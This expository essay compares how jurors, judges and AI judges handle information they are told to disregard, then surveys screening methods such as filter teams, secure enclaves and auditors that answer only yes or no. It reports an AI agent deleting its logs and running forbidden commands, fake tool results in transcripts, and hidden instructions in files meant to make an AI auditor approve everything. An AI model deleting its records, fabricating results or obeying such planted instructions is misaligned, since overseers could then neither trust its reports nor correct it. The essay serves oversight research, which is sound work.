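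Researchers have also misreported some of the results showing that instructions work. A 1973 study at the London School of Economics found that an instruction eliminated the effect of an earlier conviction in both a rape case and a theft case. Later authors variously wrote that it had worked in only one of the cases, slightly, or not at all. Reviewers still disagree about what some of the experiments found. Sklansky lists a 1981 study by Thompson and colleagues as showing that jurors obeyed an instruction to ignore inadmissible prosecution evidence, but not one to ignore inadmissible defence evidence. Wistrich and colleagues cite the same study as finding that neither instruction had any effect.

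Most experiments ask mock jurors for individual verdicts without letting them discuss the case. Sklansky considers this a bigger problem than the use of mock jurors, because comparisons with real jurors have found no major, consistent differences in how they reason. People who have to give their reasons aloud may find it harder to rely on forbidden evidence, and mock jurors sometimes remind one another to leave it out. In a 1994 study by Kerwin and Shaffer, an instruction to disregard evidence seemed to work fully for jurors who deliberated but only partly for those who did not.

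Sklansky writes that no evidence suggests deliberation makes jurors less likely to obey an instruction to disregard evidence. Wistrich and colleagues, however, cite a study by Hans and Doob in which deliberation increased the influence of inadmissible evidence. Only four of the tests that Steblay and colleagues pooled measured verdicts after deliberation. Deliberation probably helps on average, but the evidence for this is thin.

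Sklansky is right that instructions make some difference. Even the warrant ruling, the less successful of the two in the recording experiment, removed nearly half of the effect. The experiments with judges don't refute him, because Wistrich and colleagues compared judges who had to ignore the information only with judges who never saw it, which is the comparison he criticises.

Those experiments are still a problem for his argument. The judges were experienced, usually made the rulings themselves and presumably understood the reasons for them, so weak instructions or confusing rules cannot explain why the information they were supposed to disregard still influenced them so much. Most of them do decide cases alone, without the benefit of deliberation. Wistrich and colleagues admit that real cases contain much more detail, which might dilute the effect of any one fact, but they doubt it would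 have made the consultant's own admission seem unimportant.

Sklansky would also weigh the remaining influence against the ordinary errors of a trial. Ordinary disagreement among the judges was large. Two groups that received essentially the same facts about the teacher's arm, with no settlement figure, awarded averages of about $1.4 million and $800,000, although this gap could be due to chance. But such disagreement falls on both sides of the correct answer and tends to cancel out over many cases, while forbidden evidence pushes verdicts in a predictable direction. Whoever decides what people hear can exploit that. A party that expects most of the effect to survive an instruction has a reason to let the information slip and accept the judge's rebuke.

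### From courtrooms to evaluators of AI systems

There appears to be no published experiment in which people judged an AI system's conduct after being ordered to disregard part of it. The studies above all concern human conduct, mostly crimes and accidents. People may be less angry at a program than at a violent defendant, which could make damaging facts easier to set aside. But they may more readily assume that software behaves the same way every time, which would make later misconduct seem more relevant.

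The results for judges are the best guide to how expert evaluators will behave, since few people have more practice at leaving known facts out of a decision. These results give no reason to expect that technical expertise will protect evaluators from being influenced by information they were told to disregard. Anchoring is especially likely to affect evaluators, because it affects many kinds of numerical estimate. For instance, an evaluator who has seen a developer's own estimate of a model's risk will probably produce a figure closer to it than one who has not, even after deciding that the developer's methods were poor.

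The reason for the exclusion should matter too. A limit on dates is much more like the missing warrant than the inaudible recording, because the March agent's later logs are genuine and relevant, and only the terms of the review require the reviewer to ignore them. The R of 0.56 in the warrant case is therefore a better starting guess than 0, although it rests on about 20 people per group. Evaluators should find it easier to discard a record that turns out to be false, such as the fake tool results that METR's investigators found in some transcripts. Even then, the ratings of the teaching assistant suggest that evaluators should recheck any conclusions they drew from it.

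Evaluators may resist the order itself less than jurors do, because they usually agree to the scope before they start. But agreeing in advance may not be enough. In Sandberg and colleagues' first study, asking jurors to promise to disregard inadmissible evidence had no significant effect by itself.

Information that evaluators are told to disregard probably affects their answers to narrow questions less than their answers to broad ones. Whether the agent ran a command that its instructions forbade has a definite test, like whether the evidence is sufficient without the confession. Judging how serious the breach was has no such test and is more like putting a price on an injury. Whether the agent acted knowingly falls somewhere in between, and the answer depends on ambiguous log entries that evaluators can interpret differently once they know more.

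Information that should be disregarded can also influence an evaluator's work in more ways than a juror's. The deliberating jurors in Kerwin and Shaffer's study followed the instruction in their verdicts but did not change their private beliefs about the defendant's guilt. Jurors can do this because a verdict is only a word or two. An evaluator's private belief that an agent acted knowingly can influence which logs they read closely, which incidents they describe and how they describe them.

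A fairly simple study could test evaluators directly by giving them the first week's logs and varying what they learned about the third week, but finding enough evaluators would be difficult. The study would need about 200 evaluators in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the 14-point difference in the March example, and measuring R would require a third group. A smaller study could ask each evaluator to judge several cases. It could also adapt sequential unmasking, in which reviewers record a finding on the permitted evidence before they see anything else, and measure how much each evaluator's answer then changed.

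## Whether AI judges can disregard what is in their input

Language models now do much of the reviewing that people once did. They score other models during training, check answers before users see them, and read transcripts too long for a human team, as they did for METR's investigators after the Hugging Face incident. An AI judge works from its input, the text it receives for a task. If that text includes something the judge should not use, an instruction to disregard it adds text to the input but does not remove the material.

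AI judges are much easier to test than jurors, because an experimenter can run the same model on the same case hundreds of times, with and without the information it is supposed to disregard. A juror who has heard a confession cannot go back and judge the case without it.

### Earlier scores

Some systems send a rejected answer back for revision and then ask an AI judge to score it again. If the earlier score is still in the input, the new score may not be independent. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested this with eight models and 20 texts, divided equally among summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. The judges scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three conditions:

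- The judge saw only the task, the text and the scoring criteria.
- A note added that the text was a revision.
- The note also gave the number of the attempt and an earlier score.

The earlier score was a random number below 4, unrelated to the quality of the text, but the judges had no way to detect this. The texts were the same in every condition, so a judge that based its score only on the text would have given the same average score in each.

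Across 185,271 valid scores, seven of the eight models marked the texts lower when they saw an earlier score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell the most, by 0.71 points, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear effect. The average drop was only 0.05 points for code review, compared with roughly 0.3 for each of the other task types.

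These figures combine the effects of the revision note, the attempt number and the earlier score. In a closer look at GPT-4.1 on one piece of creative writing, the average score was 5.00 with no note, 4.80 with the revision note, and 4.36 with both the revision note and the earlier score. Calling the text a revision therefore accounted for about a third of the drop.

The judges were not necessarily unreasonable. A human examiner who learned that a colleague had failed an essay might also read it more critically, and that could be sensible if the colleague's mark were genuine. But a judgment influenced in this way does not provide the fresh opinion that the system was meant to obtain.

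### A warning to disregard the score

Kapetanovic and colleagues then warned the judge to use only the scoring criteria and to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes, which "MUST NOT influence your judgment". They tested this warning on GPT-4.1 with one summarization task and with 441 messages from a company's compliance system. People had sorted the messages into three categories, and an older classifier had labelled 219 correctly and 222 wrongly. They gave GPT-4.1 an invented wrong label for each of the 219 and the classifier's actual wrong label for each of the 222.

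| What the researchers measured | Effect of the earlier score or label | Effect with the warning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for one summary | −0.429 points | −0.457 points | 1.07 |
| Accuracy on the 219 messages | −7.76 percentage points | 0 | 0 |
| Mistakes corrected among the 222 messages | −10.36 percentage points | −7.21 percentage points | 0.70 |

The warning did not help with the summary. It worked much better on the 219 messages, where the average loss of accuracy disappeared, though the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 4.6. The false label still replaced 4.29% of the answers that GPT-4.1 got right when it saw no label, down from 10.18% without the warning. Accuracy stayed level because other answers improved. Among the 222 messages, about 70% of the effect remained.

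The ratios in the table are not quite the residual influence (R) used for jurors. They compare judges who received the warning and an earlier score with judges who received the warning alone. The formula for R takes as its starting point reviewers who received neither. For the summary, those judges gave an average of 4.245. The average was 3.817 with an earlier score, and 4.043 with an earlier score and the warning, so

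R = (4.043 − 4.245) / (3.817 − 4.245) ≈ 0.47

The apparent halving of the effect is misleading, because the warning also raised the average from 4.245 to 4.500 when there was no earlier score to disregard. The warning made the judge more generous in general, which hid the effect without reducing it. The distortion is even worse for the 222 messages, where R is about −0.09, as if the warning had worked completely.

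Detecting this requires a fourth group, which gets the instruction but not the information. This would be awkward in a mock trial, because jurors would wonder what they were supposed to ignore, but with an AI judge it requires only some extra runs.

### Why the effect survived

Without the warning, the judge scored the summary about 0.27 points higher for each additional point in the earlier score, so an earlier score of 3.9 led to a score about 0.8 points higher than an earlier score of 1 did. The warning reduced this slope to almost zero. A tester who compared only high and low earlier scores would have concluded that the warning worked perfectly.

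With the warning, the judge's marks no longer followed the number in the note, but they were still 0.457 points lower, on average, than when there was no earlier score. This may be because every earlier score was below the pass mark, which implied that the text had already failed. That implication could have lowered the marks even if the exact number had no effect. Testing this would require notes with passing scores, or with numbers unrelated to quality.

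Step-by-step reasoning increased the effect of the earlier score on the summary's score. When GPT-4.1 had to assess each criterion separately before scoring, the shift grew from 0.429 to 0.633 points, and the slope nearly doubled. The analysis raised the score to 4.458 when there was no earlier score, but when there was one, the score was 3.825, almost the same as without the analysis. The judge had the earlier score in its input when it wrote the analysis, so the analysis may have served to justify a low mark. On the 219 messages, accuracy fell by 5.48 points with step-by-step reasoning and by 7.76 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

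The warning tests used only one model (GPT-4.1), one summarization task, and one company's messages. Much stronger models were available by August 2026. The tests show that a plausible warning can fail, but not how often warnings fail across models and tasks.

### Irrelevant passages and general reminders

Newer models are also easily swayed by material that should not affect their decisions. In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) asked eight models to make 24 workplace decisions, each between a more cautious and a less cautious option. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the less cautious option about half the time without any extra text, but 0.5% of the time after reading an account of things going wrong, such as defects or delays.

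An account of failures might be a fair reason for caution, so a shopping task with only one correct answer provides better evidence of error. Five open-weight models had to pick the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. Some also saw a review of features that were not on the list, such as packaging. Reviews that criticised the right product or praised the wrong one more than doubled the probability of a wrong choice. Praising the wrong product raised the probability of choosing it by 19 percentage points, and criticising it raised that probability by 17, so being mentioned mattered far more than being recommended.

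Zheng and colleagues tried two remedies on other tasks. Prompting models to evaluate outside material critically reduced the effect of the failure accounts by about 37% but slightly increased the effect of success stories. The prompt also made models more cautious when they had no account to evaluate, which made the remaining effect look smaller. Zheng and colleagues call this "baseline-induced pseudo-robustness", and the warning to GPT-4.1 produced it too. The second remedy, a reminder to be objective, closed only 15–20% of the gap between models that had read opposing Reddit opinions.

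Those reminders were general, and an order to ignore a particular kind of information might work better. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested such an order. They placed short passages about unrelated experiences, such as a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before moral choices. In cases with a clearly right answer, unpleasant passages made Llama 3.2 3B more than 30 percentage points less likely to choose it. Much of that drop came from adding any passage at all, since neutral ones also made the right answer less likely. Telling models to ignore morally irrelevant context did not help consistently, and in two of the model families it made the passages' effect larger.

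Letting the models reason first reduced the effect but did not remove it. One model speculated in its reasoning that the user might be in a bad mood because of the earlier experience. Zheng and colleagues found instead that turning on reasoning in Qwen3-32B increased the effect of success stories by 23.5 points. In one example, the model acknowledged that an account was weak evidence but still relied on it. Reasoning can lead a judge to find a use for irrelevant material as well as to notice that it is irrelevant.

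### Giving the judge a reason to doubt

Mock jurors ignored a recording much more readily when the judge said it was inaudible than when the judge said the police had lacked a warrant. AI judges may respond to reasons similarly. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four models to check whether answers cited internet standards that were still in force. The judges saw summaries of the old and new standards, and sometimes an official-looking record of which standards had been replaced. For 24 of the outdated citations, the researchers removed the replacement from the record, so it wrongly listed the old standard as in force.

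Another version included a warning that the record was incomplete and might omit replacements. The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations each judge caught and the residual influence (R) of the faulty record.

| Judge | No record | Faulty record | Faulty record with warning | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 0 |
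| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 0.62 |

The warning removed nearly all the harm for three of the four judges, although Claude's improvement is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. No group in this experiment received the warning without the record, but false alarms returned only to about the level seen with no record, so the warning does not seem to have made the judges more suspicious in general.

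Three differences may explain why this warning worked when the one about earlier scores failed on the summary. It described a specific defect in the information, the judges had better evidence, and three of the four judges were recent commercial models. Shah and colleagues mention the first two as possible explanations. If the stated defect made the difference, their result gives little reason to expect judges to disregard information that is accurate but out of scope, such as the March agent's third-week logs.

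The judges also seem to have stopped relying on the record instead of weighing each entry. Given the faulty record without a warning, GPT-5.5 never wrongly reported that a standard had been replaced when a newer one had only updated it, because the record was right about those cases. With the warning, it made this mistake in 8 of 48 cases, the same number as with no record. This would be the right result if the judges had been told to disregard the record, but it is a drawback when the information is mostly good.

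A true statement could also mislead the judges. Changing the faulty entry from "in force" to the literally accurate "no replacement recorded" prevented very few of the judges' misses. The judges usually passed these answers without comment. When Shah and colleagues let them report a conflict between the record and the other evidence, Gemini did so in 14 of the 24 cases, but the others rarely or never did. An evaluator could therefore learn something by asking an AI judge about conflicts, but should not assume there are none if the judge reports none.

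### Simulated jurors

Researchers have made language models play jurors and judges, but nobody seems to have published a test in which the model is given evidence, told that a court has excluded it, and then asked for a verdict.

Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, came close. They adapted the *Bruton* case and worded the accomplice's confession in four ways, based on the Supreme Court's rulings from *Bruton* to *Samia*. About 1,200 people rated, from 0 to 10, how much the confession increased the likelihood that they would find the other defendant guilty. Three models then did the same while playing jurors with the participants' demographic characteristics. GPT-4.1's ratings were almost the same as people's on average. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the confessions 2.3 points lower, and Gemini 2.5 rated them 0.8 points higher. (The title refers to an earlier attempt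 to have models invent their own jurors, one of whom turned out to be the main character of *The Office*.)

The prompt did not contain the usual limiting instruction and asked the jurors to do exactly what that instruction forbids. Harrington and Stillwell could test the instruction fairly easily by adding it for half of the human and simulated jurors. The result would bear directly on the disagreement between the majority and the dissent in *Samia* if the models responded to the instruction as people do.

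Such a test would need evidence that strongly affects verdicts. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tested 20 models on 500 invented criminal cases, each judged with and without a statement from the defendant. Depending on the model, the severity of the verdict stayed the same in about 68–86% of comparisons. The statement made verdicts slightly harsher on average for 15 of the models. The models were supposed to consider the statement, so their verdicts don't show whether they could ignore one. But if the statement had been inadmissible, its small effect would have made R almost impossible to estimate.

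Evidence on whether simulated jurors share human biases is mixed. In *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, Sun, Zappala and colleagues repeated a mock-jury experiment on sexual assault cases with GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* reports that the models were more consistent than people and slower to convict in these cases, but had some of the same psychological biases.

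Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had previously considered. They varied whether the case portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent, and sympathy influenced it less than it did the judges, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?*. However, sympathy is easier to separate from a legal question than a relevant fact is. The human judges whom Wistrich and colleagues tested struggled to disregard relevant facts, such as what a man had admitted to his lawyer.

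### When extra information helps

Withholding everything that might sway an AI judge would also remove information that makes it more accurate. Graders often receive information that the model they are grading does not have, such as an answer key. The record of replaced standards served a similar purpose in the experiment by Shah and colleagues. When the record was correct, every judge caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations, compared with between 31 and 46 when they had only the summaries. The correct record also eliminated false alarms about updated standards for three of the judges and cut Claude's from nine to four.

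AI judges do not always defer to privileged information. Shah and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues in which judges often ignored an incorrect reference answer. How much a judge relies on extra information seems to depend on the task and the form of the information, so the results for earlier scores may not apply to answer keys.

Models can also learn to leave irrelevant material out of their reasoning. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, added up to 15 irrelevant facts to arithmetic problems. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta got every step right in 43% of solutions with one irrelevant fact, but only 19% with 15. Training models on problems with many irrelevant facts improved their performance, including on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

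This suggests that training may work where a warning fails. But a correct solution to an arithmetic problem doesn't use an irrelevant number, so a program can check whether the model used it. Forbidden evidence is often relevant, so there is no obvious reason why training a model to ignore useless facts would make it ignore the March agent's deletion of its logs.

### Asking a copy that never saw it

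A passage in a model's input can affect every word the model writes, but a second copy of the model can judge the same case without the passage.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared this approach with instructions. They gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, both with varying race and gender and with no mention of either. The table shows how far, on average, the models' answers were from the answers they gave without this information, measured in the logarithm of the odds of a "yes", where 0 means identical answers.

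| Instruction to the model | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Decide from a redacted version, with the original still in the input | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A distance of 3.85 means that mentioning race and gender typically multiplied or divided the odds of a "yes" by about 47. Every instruction made the distance larger. Most of the instructions reduced the models' average preference for particular groups, so a test of averages would have shown some improvement even though individual decisions moved further from what the model would have decided without seeing race and gender. The instructions may have added some of this distance by changing the models' answers in general, as the warning about earlier scores did.

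Christian and Mazor found a clear case of overcorrection in a separate test with 60 disputes between two people. GPT-4.1 favoured whichever person was the user by an average of 9.34 points on the same scale. When the user told it not to be sycophantic, it favoured the other person by 5.94 points. A neutral judge would score 0, so R is about −0.64.

The researchers then showed each model the answer of a fresh copy that had received a properly redacted version. In the decisions about race and gender, both models mostly adopted the copy's answer, and their decisions were closer to the blind ones than with no instruction. In the disputes, bias towards the user shrank but did not disappear. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it did not. Using the copy's verdict directly would be safer than letting the first model overrule it.

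Preparing the copy's input is the hard part. When models were told to ignore race and gender and could choose to consult a copy, GPT-4.1 did so in only 24% of cases. About a third of the requests it wrote still contained gendered pronouns, as did 78% of Qwen's. Zheng and colleagues also recommend making the final decision in a fresh context, but they have not tested this. They caution that whoever selects the facts could omit or distort relevant ones. A fresh copy also keeps whatever the model learned in training. If the training data included news reports about the March deletions, the copy might still have information about them without being given the logs.

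Even so, evaluators can measure how forbidden information influenced a single case by comparing the AI judge with a fresh copy that has not seen that information. OpenAI made a similar comparison after its graders accidentally read models' reasoning. Experiments on jurors can measure only the average influence across different people. Unlike a juror's memory, an AI inspector's can also be erased if it sees information it should not have.

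In the March case, the company could run an AI judge several times each on the first-week logs alone, on all the logs, and on all the logs with an instruction to disregard the third week. If the instruction worked, the judge would reach the same verdict about as often with the full logs and the instruction as with the first week alone. Adding the instruction to the first-week logs would show whether the wording itself changed the verdict, though the instruction would also hint at later events.

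## Ways to keep out-of-scope information from reaching the reviewer

Before a human reviewer or a fresh copy of an AI judge can decide a case without seeing out-of-scope information, someone or something else must go through the whole record and choose what to pass on. How well this works depends on who or what does the screening, what it misses, and whether anyone can check the result.

### Fixing the order of disclosure

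Forensic laboratories have worked on keeping irrelevant information from reviewers for much longer than AI evaluators have. Fingerprint examiners only have to decide whether two prints match, yet over 40% of the time they also learn about the suspect's criminal history (Dror, 2025, *Biased and Biasing*). The history can't help them compare the prints, but it can make a doubtful match look better. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports that fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements when they received information about the case. In the paper's own experiment, volunteers compared a photograph of an unknown criminal with three possible matches. They tended to pick whichever person had supposedly committed similar crimes, although the researchers had assigned the criminal histories at random.

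Some information is both biasing and necessary. A fingerprint examiner has to see the suspect's print to make a comparison, but an examiner who sees it first may start finding its features in a smudged mark from the crime scene. Dror and six colleagues proposed linear sequential unmasking for this problem in *Context Management Toolbox* (2015). The examiner studies the mark alone, writes down its features, and only then sees the suspect's print. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that examiners may revise their notes afterwards, but the procedure limits the changes and requires them to document each one.

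An expanded version covers other kinds of forensic work. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, it puts the least biasing, most objective and most relevant material first, so a pathologist would start by examining the body.

The evidence that context sways examiners is much stronger than the evidence that sequential unmasking protects them. Dror cites studies in which the order of information affected experts' conclusions, but these don't measure how many errors a laboratory avoids by controlling that order. *Decision-making at the crime scene* points out that it is also unclear how investigators could follow the procedure at a scene. The procedure's one certain benefit is a dated record of what the examiner thought before learning more. If the conclusion later changes, anyone can see when it changed and what the examiner had just read.

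### Case managers

A forensic laboratory can keep out information an examiner never needs by using a case manager, who reads the whole file, deals with the police, and gives each examiner only what the task requires. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a similar arrangement in the Dutch police. One examiner knows the context, assesses the quality of the mark, and decides how thoroughly to search for a match. The search system then displays little more than a case number, an identifier for the mark, and the unit that entered it. Examiners also cannot work on cases from their own region, because they might have heard something about them.

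Everyone has to trust the case manager's choices, and even sensible choices can reveal information that was meant to be withheld. For example, after an assault in a flat, the Dutch police would put more effort into a bloody mark on the hallway wall than into a mark on the inside of the front door, and a colleague who noticed the extra effort might guess the reason for it.

Dror would extend the idea to judges by having one judge rule on whether evidence is admissible and another decide the case. The experiments in which judges failed to disregard evidence they had just excluded support this well, though it would take a second judge's time. He also argues that anyone who checks a colleague's result should not know beforehand what it was. In April 2024, an Oregon court excluded testimony that a second firearms examiner had verified the first examiner's conclusions, because the second had known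 them in advance.

Dror's most useful argument is that the same evidence can be counted twice. Suppose a DNA examiner knows that an eyewitness picked out the suspect, and this influences how the examiner reads an ambiguous sample. The jury then hears from the eyewitness directly and again, without realising it, through the DNA result. Similarly, in the March case, if a reviewer of the first week knows about the deleted logs, and a court later considers both the reviewer's report and the deletions, the deletions could count twice. It therefore makes sense to keep the deletions from the reviewer even if the court is entitled to consider them.

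### Prosecutors' filter teams

American prosecutors use filter teams when they seize records that may include confidential communications between lawyers and clients. A separate group of government lawyers and agents reads everything, removes the protected material, and passes the rest to the prosecutors on the case. The person under investigation has to trust the prosecutors' own colleagues to do this properly.

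Several courts have been unwilling to rely on filter teams. In *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* (2006), a federal appeal court compared using one to leaving a fox in charge of a henhouse. It said that a filter team can make mistakes or act dishonestly, and cited the prosecution of Manuel Noriega, in which a team had let through recordings of conversations with his lawyers. The court allowed the people claiming confidentiality to review the documents first.

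In 2019, another appeal court stopped a filter team from reviewing files seized from a Baltimore law firm. Agents were investigating one of its lawyers and a client, but more than 99% of the roughly 52,000 emails they took had no apparent connection to that client. Some concerned other people the same prosecutors' office was investigating. The court objected that deciding what is confidential is a judge's job, and that a magistrate had approved the arrangement without hearing from the firm. In 2021, however, a third appeal court approved a version in which the owners of the documents made the first selection and the team needed a judge's permission to release anything disputed.

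A prosecutor's filter team may let too much through. A company that screens its own AI system's logs has the opposite incentive, so its lawyers may hold too much back. In both cases, the remedy is to let the other side, or someone neutral, challenge the selection before the reviewer sees it.

### Kastigar hearings

Courts sometimes require proof that restricted information did not leak. The American government can force witnesses to testify about their own crimes if it promises not to use the testimony against them, but it may still prosecute them with other evidence. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the burden is then on the prosecution to prove that all its evidence came from sources wholly independent of the testimony.

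Oliver North's case shows how demanding this can be. In 1987, North testified to Congress under such a promise, on live television, about secret arms sales to Iran. Before he testified, the prosecutors sealed the evidence they already had, and they avoided news coverage of the hearings. A jury convicted him in 1989, but an appeal court set the convictions aside the next year because many of the trial witnesses had followed his testimony, and it might have altered their own. The court ordered a check of the evidence witness by witness and, if necessary, line by line. When one important witness said that North's testimony had influenced his own, the prosecution dropped the case.

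If the party relying on the verdict bears the burden of proof, nobody has to ask reviewers whether something influenced them, which they may not know. But courts disagree about how far the protection extends. Some have worried that prosecutors who have read the forbidden testimony will use it to plan their questions or choose their targets, even if they never present it, while others have held that such use does not matter. It would matter a lot for AI evaluators, because knowing about the third week could determine which first-week entries they read.

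### Double-blind evaluation

Compartments run by people depend on discretion, and engineers have tried to replace some of that discretion with hardware. On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial in which a developer and an outside evaluator tested a model without showing each other their secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that one side normally has to take a risk. Either the evaluator sends in its test questions, which might end up in the next model's training data, or the developer hands over the model's weights, which an outsider might leak.

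In the trial described in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), both sides sent their material to a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip first produced a signed digital fingerprint of the software it was running, and each side checked this against the fingerprint it expected before uploading anything. The developer provided the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator provided the questions and any scoring code. Nothing ran until both sides had approved the code. Either side could black out parts of its own code if the enclave could confirm that those parts used only functions from an approved list, none of which could send data out.

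AVERI, a research institute, used this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unreleased questions from the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute did the same with its own questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the model's answers. AVERI received the answers, and its staff scored them. In an earlier trial in 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used only public material.

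In theory, an evaluator only has to trust that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer will not conspire. The pilot required more trust because Google owned both the model and the cloud. Google's services also signed and verified the report identifying the software running in the enclave. Gemini relied on some proprietary code that would have taken too much engineering to replace, so AVERI agreed to proceed even though it could not inspect everything. Trask and colleagues disclose these weaknesses and plan to work on them.

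They put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 article by the chipmaker Nvidia, not from the pilot. They consider legal agreements and code review the main obstacle now.

The published procedure doesn't include a check that the developer has uploaded the model its customers use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes special hardware that would verify which model the evaluator was testing and show both sides only the final result. Even this hardware would not help with records of past conduct, such as the March logs, because an enclave can only process the files someone chooses to put in it.

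### An auditor that can only say yes or no

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, April 2026) describes a design that puts the reviewer, an AI auditor, inside a secure enclave, where it can list, search and read a company's private files. An outsider sends it questions, and a filter blocks every reply except "true", "false", "unsure" and "error".

If there are four possible replies, each reveals at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A limit of 40 questions therefore caps the leak at 80 bits, too little to reveal a 256-bit encryption key, let alone a whole program. But the cap does almost nothing to protect out-of-scope information, because one bit can be enough to reveal it. In the March case, an outsider could ask whether the agent deleted any logs after the first week. To prevent this, the company and the outsider would have to agree on which questions can be asked, which Rowstron mentions as an easy extension.

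Rowstron tested the auditor on the code published with 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. Each audit covered five questions and took 20 to 85 minutes. The first two questions were whether the code matched the paper and whether it had produced the paper's results. With the right paper, 37 of the 42 answers to these questions were yes, and the other five seemed correct on inspection. When Rowstron substituted a random wrong paper, all 42 answers were no.

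The auditor was less consistent on the other three questions, which asked about the code alone, such as whether it was complete. Swapping the paper should not have affected these answers, but 18 of the 63 (29%) changed. Rowstron puts this at less than 20%, which is true only if the total includes the two questions whose answers were supposed to change. Most of the changed answers seem to have been borderline, and Rowstron suggests asking for probabilities instead of a single word. This instability is a serious drawback for a reviewer who has to decide whether an agent acted "knowingly".

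The privacy protection was also incomplete. The experiment only imitated an enclave because Rowstron's computer could not create a real one. The auditor sent what it read to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so Google received parts of the files. A small model inside the enclave would avoid this but would probably give worse answers.

A dishonest company could also hide instructions in its files telling the auditor to approve everything. Rowstron accepts that the design can't prevent this and relies on detecting it afterwards. The company must commit to a digital fingerprint of every file at the start, and both sides sign a running record of what the auditor reads, so any hidden instruction the auditor reads leaves evidence. But only the company can decrypt the detailed report, so an outsider who suspects a trick might need a court order to prove it. The fingerprints also can't show whether the company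 left files out before the audit began.

### Wiping the inspector's memory

Rowstron's auditor keeps nothing from one session to the next. This is normal for a language model, because reading a file doesn't change its weights. What the model has read exists only in its input and temporary memory, so the operator can remove the information by erasing both. A company might therefore let an AI inspector read secrets that it would never show to a person.

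The right time to wipe the inspector's memory depends on what the company wants to protect. Wiping it after the verdict protects trade secrets, but by then the inspector has already used everything it read. To protect the verdict from out-of-scope information, one copy of the model must screen the records and a fresh copy must judge what remains. The operator must also erase every other copy of the data. When an auditor consults a remote model, as Rowstron's did, shutting down the enclave does not erase any records the remote provider keeps.

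Forgetting between questions can also make an auditor worse at its job. One of the 21 codebases, StreamBox, consisted largely of empty files. The auditor, which carried nothing over from one question to the next, correctly found that the code did not implement the system in the paper, but also rated it as complete and of good prototype quality. A coding tool that considered all five questions together concluded that there was nothing to rate.

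How well the hardware protects information also depends on who might attack it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider what rival states would need to check each other's AI development confidentially. They expect that a determined state could get around checks built into chips until researchers solve several hard problems. A company hiring an auditor faces less of a threat, but the same hardware problems apply.

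### Checking without reading

Some methods let an auditor check data without reading it. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes SealCall, a system that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. The user's software turns the task, the proposed action and the relevant history into a list of numbers and encrypts it. The outside auditor compares this list with encrypted examples of unsafe actions using homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on numbers without decrypting them. The auditor sends back scores that only the user's software can decrypt, and the software then allows or blocks the action.

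SealCall had an average F1 score of 0.84 on 1,252 test actions. F1 falls with both missed dangers and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. Encryption changed none of the 760 decisions that Luo and colleagues compared, and each scoring took about 0.18 seconds. The weak point is the step before encryption, when the user's software selects which history to include. If it leaves out a restriction the user imposed, the auditor can't detect the omission. In the March case, a company that ran this software would choose the evidence and be the only one to see the scores.

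A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. A company could use one to prove that a fixed calculation on its private logs gave a certain result, for example that none of the commands came from a forbidden list. But deciding whether the agent acted knowingly requires judgement, and zero-knowledge checking has limits when a claim depends on an outside source of answers, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory test. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (October 2026), Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız call such a source an oracle and prove that no zero-knowledge method can verify every claim that depends on one, even if the checker has plenty of time.

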